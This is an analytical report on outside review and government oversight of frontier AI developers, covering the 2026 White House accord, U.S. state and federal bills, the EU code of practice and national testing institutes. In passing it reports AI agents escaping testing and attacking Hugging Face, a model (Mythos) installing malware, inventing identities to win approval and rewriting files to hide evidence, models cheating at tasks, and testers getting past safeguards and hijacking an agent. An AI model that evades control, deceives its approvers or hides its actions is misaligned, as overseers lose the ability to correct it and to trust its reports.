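On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes most of the text. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

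The accord leaves the details of outside review to the companies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, supervising agency, named auditors or technical standards. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and nobody has to publish it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

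The auditor's task under the accord is also fairly narrow, since it covers only whether controls are "operating as intended". This should catch a fault like the one at Anthropic, where bioweapon filters were not running on the company's contractor platforms. But a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

*Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord asked for less than the companies had publicly demanded that month. The first claim gives the companies too much credit, because the Future of Life Institute had found in July that almost none of them had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. A company that takes the third layer seriously would therefore have to change what it does. The signatories also agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into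 law later.

### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

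These are duties to disclose, so a company that makes little use of outsiders can comply by saying so, though the public can then compare it with its competitors. The framework has some force because the state can fine a company that promises an outside review in it and then skips the review.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53 on frameworks and disclosure, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

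California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI models and applications, and given participating companies some legal protection. The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea, planned to bring back a refined version in California and other states in 2026, with changes to the legal protection.

### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

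Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, serious autonomous crime or a model evading control.

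The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework and to assess its internal controls. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

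Auditors would get timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, though the company could make them read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the audit revealed that the company had broken its framework, the federal government could seek up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A lapse of 300 days, roughly as long as Anthropic's filters were off, could cost a company up to $300 million if it had promised in its framework to run the filters.

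Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also face a much more demanding review by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that they would have to hire. It would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. The thresholds include affiliates, so Google DeepMind would count as part of Google.

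| Instrument | Status | Is review required? | Who chooses and pays? | Licence needed? | Who receives the report? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Promised, but not by law | The developer | No | A committee of its board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but the developer must disclose its use of outsiders | The developer | No | No set recipient | Nothing specific, but the state can fine a company for breaking its framework |
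| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 2027 | As in SB 53 | The developer | No | No set recipient | Nothing specific, but the state can fine a company for breaking the law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | House bill | Yes, every year | The developer | No | The developer, which then sends it to officials and publishes a redacted copy | Fines if the developer broke its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | House bill | Yes, with a report at least every six months | The developer | Yes | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, with a redacted copy for the public | The developer must respond, and the government can restrict a model if the danger is imminent |

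Saxena reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December. Even if it passed then, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so compulsory verification might not start until 2028.

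The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reports, which would displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal law.

### How licensed verifiers would work

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would judge whether a company had fixed a problem. The Commerce Department would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Verifiers could compete to develop better testing methods because the government would not prescribe one.

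However, all verifiers would apply the same standard, which requires a company's precautions to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is awkward for a safety reviewer such as METR, which can estimate whether a model might start a rogue deployment but has no special expertise in the model's value to medicine or business. A verifier that expects enormous benefits could correctly apply the standard and still accept considerable danger.

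After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considered these steps adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. These deadlines would greatly improve on the pace of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

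Under the bill, the company and the verifier would give the government the full evidence on request. This addresses part of the problem in METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic, because someone besides METR could have checked the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public would get less information than the government. The company would publish the redacted report, and only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction. The bill gives verifiers no right to publish on their own, so on this point it would offer them less than METR negotiated with Anthropic.

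Another weakness of the bill is that its verification rules let the government fine a company for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file its reports, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. If a verifier found a company's monitoring inadequate but saw no imminent danger, the company could reply that it planned no changes, and the verifier could call that reply inadequate. Publicity might then do some good, but the government could fine the company only if it had also broken some other rule.

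If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. Longer orders would need a written finding and renewal every 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

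Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have the power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, because a government that can only publish a criticism or shut down a model will probably hesitate to shut it down, and many of the faults reviewers have found so far, such as weaknesses in monitoring, call for a response between the two.

### Legal protection and lenient verifiers

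SB 813 was meant to attract companies to voluntary outside testing, partly by offering a certification that could help them if someone later sued. But a certificate based on weak testing could protect a company as well as one based on rigorous testing. An injured person might then have a harder time winning compensation because the tester had missed the problem.

The FRONTIER Act offers developers no such protection, since review would be mandatory, but it does protect licensed verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, a verifier that had followed the rules would have a complete defence.

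A small nonprofit could not pay for a disaster costing billions, and without protection from lawsuits it might refuse the work or fill its reports with disclaimers. But the fear of being sued might also help make a verifier careful, and the bill removes most of that fear.

That makes it more important to stop companies from choosing lenient verifiers. The company would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, since the bill provides no public money for the work. Verifiers with similar licences would compete for a few very large customers. A strict verifier might lose its contract to a competitor that asked fewer questions, which would give other verifiers a reason to be less strict.

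The bill has several defences against this. Commerce could require a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The same would apply if models the verifier had approved did not meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on competition and independence in the market.

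Fathom relies heavily on the threat of losing a licence, describing the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". For catastrophic risks, outcomes may come too late and too rarely to sort good verifiers from bad ones. Suppose a lenient verifier's customers together had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in five years, which would leave the verifier with a perfect record. Commerce would therefore have to find lenient verifiers by repeating their work, which requires its own skilled staff. The bill does not assign verifiers to companies or make companies change them regularly, though either would also help.

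A shortage of verifiers would cause the opposite problem. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, warns that a few licensed assessors could become a bottleneck. The heaviest duties apply only to very large developers, so a start-up would not have to wait for a verifier. Still, METR, Apollo Research and the other established reviewers are small, and some might struggle to prove their independence, depending largely on how Commerce defined it. METR, for example, has accepted free use of OpenAI's models and employs former staff of several developers.

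An earlier draft of the legislation, from June, would have applied licensed verification to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that also does the government's own AI evaluations, would have issued the licences. Raising the threshold to $5 billion eases the shortage of verifiers but leaves out companies that could still train dangerous models.

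### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

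Dropping the licence would let existing reviewers start sooner, without needing a government department's approval. It would also remove the main penalty for a lenient reviewer. The two bills also differ on emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model first and defend the decision afterwards, and courts could intervene only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary had issued a final order. Anthropic's bill would have made the government persuade a judge before restricting a model. That protects companies from a careless or politically motivated order, but an AI system could do its damage in hours, and a judge may need days to understand the evidence.

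### Advice to government

Reviewers also influence policy by telling officials what they have learned. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate on 30 September, soon after the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This is useful to lawmakers because companies' accounts can make their monitoring sound more like human supervision than it is.

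It is hard to find anything the government adopted as a result of Painter's testimony. Trump and the companies had signed their accord the day before, and Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act two months earlier, so any effect would have to come through later amendments. The bill already came close to some of the terms METR proposed in October, since it would require verifiers to describe limits on their access and companies to explain their redactions. It would give verifiers access to staff, but it does not guarantee the private interviews METR also wanted.

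Fathom has had more visible success. It promoted licensed or certified private verifiers in the states, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, adopted the model. Congress has not yet granted the earlier government powers that Fathom asked for. Fathom's praise for the bill is hardly neutral, since it developed the model, but it does no reviews itself, so officials don't have to take its findings on trust.

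Developers also give advice. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that included third-party audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory outside review. OpenAI has a large stake in how strict those audits would be. A reviewer such as METR has a similar but smaller conflict of interest, because a law requiring reviews would create more work for it.

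Officials may also want more evidence from a reviewer than it has volunteered. AI Central reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and planned to compel testimony from METR as well as from company executives. METR's testimony might include information that its agreements prevent it from publishing. Companies might then share less with reviewers, unless the law required them to share the information anyway.

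### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce such laws.

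California's lawsuit against OpenAI appears to use outside reviewers' findings, but how much it relies on them is unclear. In the complaint's opening pages, the state credits OpenAI and unnamed "third parties" with identifying attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, without naming METR. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, gives the complaint's figures for the number of agents involved, which match METR's. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR, so the match alone does not prove that the state took the figures from METR.

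OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that the higher figure also exceeded what outside researchers had found. The figure does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's allegations.

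METR could hardly have found the other incidents, because its mandate covered only one attack. The attorney general could issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, but the state complains that OpenAI supplied little in response beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and withheld details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

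OpenAI uses outside review in its own defence. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman lists the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the company's responses to the incident. Publishing METR's report counts in OpenAI's favour, but the lawsuit is largely about whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring were adequate, and the investigators had no mandate to judge either. A court or official who took the report as approval of OpenAI's safeguards would misunderstand what METR intended.

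### Citing, requiring and acting on a review

A government commits to very little when it cites a review. Officials can quote a figure without checking how the reviewer reached it, and they can use only what the developer allowed the reviewer to publish. The California complaint may be an example. Painter's testimony gave lawmakers similar material to cite.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside reviews, while SB 53 requires a company only to disclose how it uses third parties. Mandatory reviews give officials regular evidence and stop a company from backing out when the questions become unwelcome, but they do not oblige officials to read the reports or respond to them.

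A government acts on a review when the findings change what it makes a company do. The clearest case would be an emergency order following a verifier's referral. In response to the Hugging Face attack, California is asking a court to impose changes on OpenAI, but its case also draws on OpenAI's admissions and the state's own investigation, so a reviewer's findings are at most part of the reason. A reviewer's mistakes do more harm when a government acts on them, because officials could halt a useful model after a false alarm or leave a dangerous one alone after an unjustified approval.

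### The case for voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review can point out that the methods are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that third-party audits and other important parts of OpenAI's federal blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A law passed too early could require everyone to follow a poor method. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting verifiers choose their methods, but they would still have to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before anyone has a reliable way to do so.

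Companies may also be more open with a reviewer they invited. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR much as they would to colleagues. Its lawyers might want to attend those conversations if they could lead to a fine of $1 million a day. A company could reasonably want to show a reviewer a problem it does not yet understand without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

Critics of regulation add that established companies can afford audits more easily than their competitors. AI Central reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson considers the leading developers' safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would exempt companies with small revenues or modest AI spending from both kinds of compulsory review, which addresses much of this objection.

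### The case for mandatory review

Voluntary review works best at companies that already want it. Much of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, which has invited more scrutiny than its competitors, and more recently from OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. A law could also cover reluctant companies, provided they met its thresholds.

Reviewers also have to be careful with the companies that invite them, as METR has admitted about its own work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could still replace a verifier it disliked, but it would have to hire another, and the Commerce Department would already have the first verifier's report.

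OpenAI voluntarily disclosed 27 incidents, but a state investigation revealed that there had been more than 80. OpenAI had by then published technical reports and let in outsiders, so the gap is the best recent evidence for making outside review compulsory. OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving some incidents out, such as their being minor, but an outsider with a legal right to the records could have checked those reasons.

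Some lawmakers think private review is not enough, even if the law requires it. Amuse on X reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees, but they would need the technical staff that private organisations already have trouble finding.

The case for making compliance audits mandatory is stronger than the case for requiring outside verification that a company's precautions are adequate. An auditor can already check whether a filter was running, whether the company held a promised review, or whether staff followed up on an alert. These checks require access and patience more than new science, and there is little reason to leave them voluntary. Judging whether the precautions are good enough is much harder, and two competent verifiers could disagree in good faith. Congress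 could require the audits immediately and make verification reports advisory for their first few years, while the Commerce Department compares the verifiers' methods and learns which ones to trust.

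## Europe's code of practice and governments' own evaluators

Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, but the European Union already regulates the most advanced models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of these models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the resulting safety documents. Britain and the United States have no comparable national law, but each has a government institute that tests models itself.

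### What companies send to the AI Office

Most leading developers have chosen to meet the Act's requirements by following a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Companies must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

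| Document | What it covers | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Model report | The model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the case for releasing it | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Updated model report | Changes to the model or the evidence | Within five business days of approval, and usually at least every six months for the most capable models |
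| Serious incident report | What happened, the harm and the model's part in it | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and model reports, unless national security law requires a company to withhold part of a model report. The public gets only summaries, from which companies may remove commercial secrets.

In the model report, a company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that explanation. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are more informative than hand-picked ones, but five is very few. If a model cheated in 5% of its attempts, five samples would include any cheating only about 23% of the time.

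A company can send the model report as late as the day of release, and the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if it gets an interim version. Officials may therefore start reading after the public has begun using the model. A model that never goes on the market apparently needs no report, which would exclude the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The incident rules may still apply to such a model. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and OpenAI notified the EU of the attack, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

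### When a company must use outside evaluators

With two exceptions, a company that follows the code must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, in addition to running its own tests.

A company can skip outside tests for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The exception mostly helps companies releasing smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, since a new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor. However, once a benchmark stops registering gains, as Anthropic's most concrete tests had by August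 2026, a much stronger model can match the old score. The exception then depends on the company's own judgement of the other two conditions.

The other exception applies if a company searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office. A search may fail because there are few established evaluators, or because the company offered terms that no credible evaluator would accept. Officials would need to look at the terms to tell the difference.

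A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. For individual testers, the code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used test of their own design, or three years of work in the field. The evaluator must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control its conclusions. The code does not explicitly prohibit fees. An evaluator with many clients could probably accept a fee, but one that got most of its income from a single developer would find it hard to claim independence.

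The rule on access is vaguer. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define appropriate as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. That still lets the company decide first what an assessment needs. One developer might conclude that a test for hidden misbehaviour requires white-box access, while another might conclude that black-box access is enough. Both could claim to follow the code. The company must at least describe the access it gave to the AI Office, or have the evaluators do so.

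The code is stricter about testing after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct. They may not delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing them would materially increase the risk.

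All these rules concern tests of the model. The code calls for outside review of the company's risk management only "as appropriate", so it does not require an organisation like METR to check the company's argument for weak inferences. In the European system, that job falls mainly to the AI Office.

### The AI Office's powers

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU without signing must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. The Commission considers the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. The Future of Life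 Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also uses the code's rule as a yardstick for non-signatories, listing it beside the practices of eight developers, including Meta and DeepSeek.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the company withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million that California can fine a company for a violation. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’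 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that fines and recalls are for cases in which these talks are not enough.

The Office used its new powers in less than a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients. Press reports said that more than 30 companies had received requests, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* attributes that figure to a separate set about copyright and training data. Companies can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This gives the Office a large advantage over METR, which had to take many of Anthropic's checklist answers on trust in 2025.

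If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself. Under the AI Act, it can also appoint outside experts to do this, so private evaluators may work for the regulator instead of the developer. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can formally alert it to a model that seems to pose a specific risk across the EU. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said officials were drawing on the 60-member panel's recommendations, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

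The Office may have too few staff to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. In September, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on what companies and their chosen evaluators report.

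### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, often before release and with many of the usual restrictions removed. It works under voluntary agreements and gives its findings to the developers. It cannot approve or ban a model (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*).

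The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. These agreements are also voluntary, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the center had no permanent legal standing.

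In September 2025, OpenAI described what both institutes had found in its products. The American center discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other tools on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over its session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it access to prototypes of the safeguards, to models that would not refuse requests, and to the reasoning of the system that monitored for dangerous content. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

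This work was useful, and OpenAI had good reason to welcome it, but it shows less about what happens when an institute finds a problem that a company can't fix in a day. In a 2026 test, the British institute saw Anthropic's Mythos try to install malicious software, invent identities to get its actions approved, and rewrite files to hide the evidence, without being specifically told to. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. They could report the behaviour, but only Anthropic could decide how it should affect the model's use.

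The British institute publishes a fair amount, including research on how models cheat at tasks. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing and makes no policy recommendations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's science ministry (DSIT), says the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

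The American center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress started asking why. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up equity in the company to take the job. The next director resigned after a few months. Officials at the center were now also reporting informally to the White House. Some critics feared that this would make the center soften its findings to benefit the industry, while others thought it might bring more influence and money.

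### When access depends on another government

In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter that month, the British institute said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described the tests as resuming after an American block.

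Britain has one of the best-funded public evaluators in the world, but a request from another government may have been enough to interrupt its work. An evaluator's expertise is of limited use without a right to access the models. Narayan promised to legislate where necessary, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

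American testing is also becoming more secretive. An executive order from June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with any model that meets the standard before its first release to selected partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

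### State institutes and private nonprofits

| | British institute | American center | Private nonprofits such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge | Can draw on it | Can test in classified settings | Generally none |
| Money | Government, roughly $80 million a year | Government, $10 million a year | Mainly donors, with some fees or free use of models from developers |
| Political direction | Answers to ministers | Answers to the Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | None, but developers can end the work |
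| Publication | Regular reports and research | Has stopped publishing evaluations | Depends on the agreement with each developer |
| Power over developers | None | None of its own | None |

A state institute's clearest advantage is its access to state secrets. A tester judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon may need to know at which steps earlier weapons programmes failed, and governments rarely share that with nonprofits. Public funding also means that an institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, although it still needs their cooperation.

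The British and American institutes are closer to METR than to the AI Office in legal power. Like METR, they work by invitation, although a government can apply pressure in ways that a nonprofit can't.

### Does a government with its own experts need private reviewers?

A government that can hire enough good people probably doesn't need private reviewers for tests involving weapons secrets. Private reviewers are more useful for examining how a company works and whether its safety argument is coherent, as METR has done at Anthropic. The British and American institutes mainly test models and safeguards. The AI Office has the legal power to question a company about its practices, but it would need many more staff to keep six people inside each major developer.

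Private reviewers also give the public evidence that doesn't depend on the government of the day. While the American center was silent, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and its study of Anthropic's research. Companies redacted both, but no minister or White House official could block their publication.

Outsiders could also check the government's own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that if the National Security Agency both writes and applies the standard, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. But they depend on government contracts, so they would be better at finding technical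 errors than at publicly contradicting the agencies that fund them.

Governments risk treating private reviewers as a substitute for public ones. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing has if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A government that gave up its own experts would have nobody able to tell a careful private review from a lenient one. The two kinds of reviewer work best together, with private groups doing much of the close reading and officials able to demand the evidence behind it.

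### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers, mostly by video, to discuss AI safety. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for assessing risks and to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository. Developers also promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. The Next Web reported that the Call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

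The EU's code relies on the same loose term but defines it, and the AI Office can question a company's interpretation, whereas nobody has that role under the Paris Call.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* reported that the leaders of Britain and Japan and the American Treasury secretary took part, but their countries did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence may make little practical difference because it has signed the EU's more demanding code, which Meta has not.

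## When governments relied on private reviewers in other industries

Governments have let private reviewers do part of their work for decades. In aviation, finance, medical devices and accounting, disasters exposed weaknesses in this arrangement and led to new rules. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories can no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors.

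| Industry | Reviewer | What it judged | Who chose and paid it | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Boeing's own employees | Whether parts of a design met safety rules | Boeing | Final approval of the design, and any checks it did not delegate |
| Bonds | Credit rating agencies | How likely a borrower was to repay | The seller of the bond | The choice of which agencies' ratings counted |
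| Medical devices | Private "notified bodies" | Whether a high-risk device could go on sale | The manufacturer | Licensing the bodies and withdrawing dangerous devices |
| Company accounts | Accounting firms | Whether accounts gave a fair picture | The company | Disclosure rules and action against fraud |
| Pollution in Gujarat | Certified audit firms | How much a factory polluted | The factory | Certifying auditors, inspecting factories and punishing them |

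### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has delegated some of its checks for more than 50 years because its staff is too small to do them all. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing appoints about 1,500 of its employees to check designs for the agency. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

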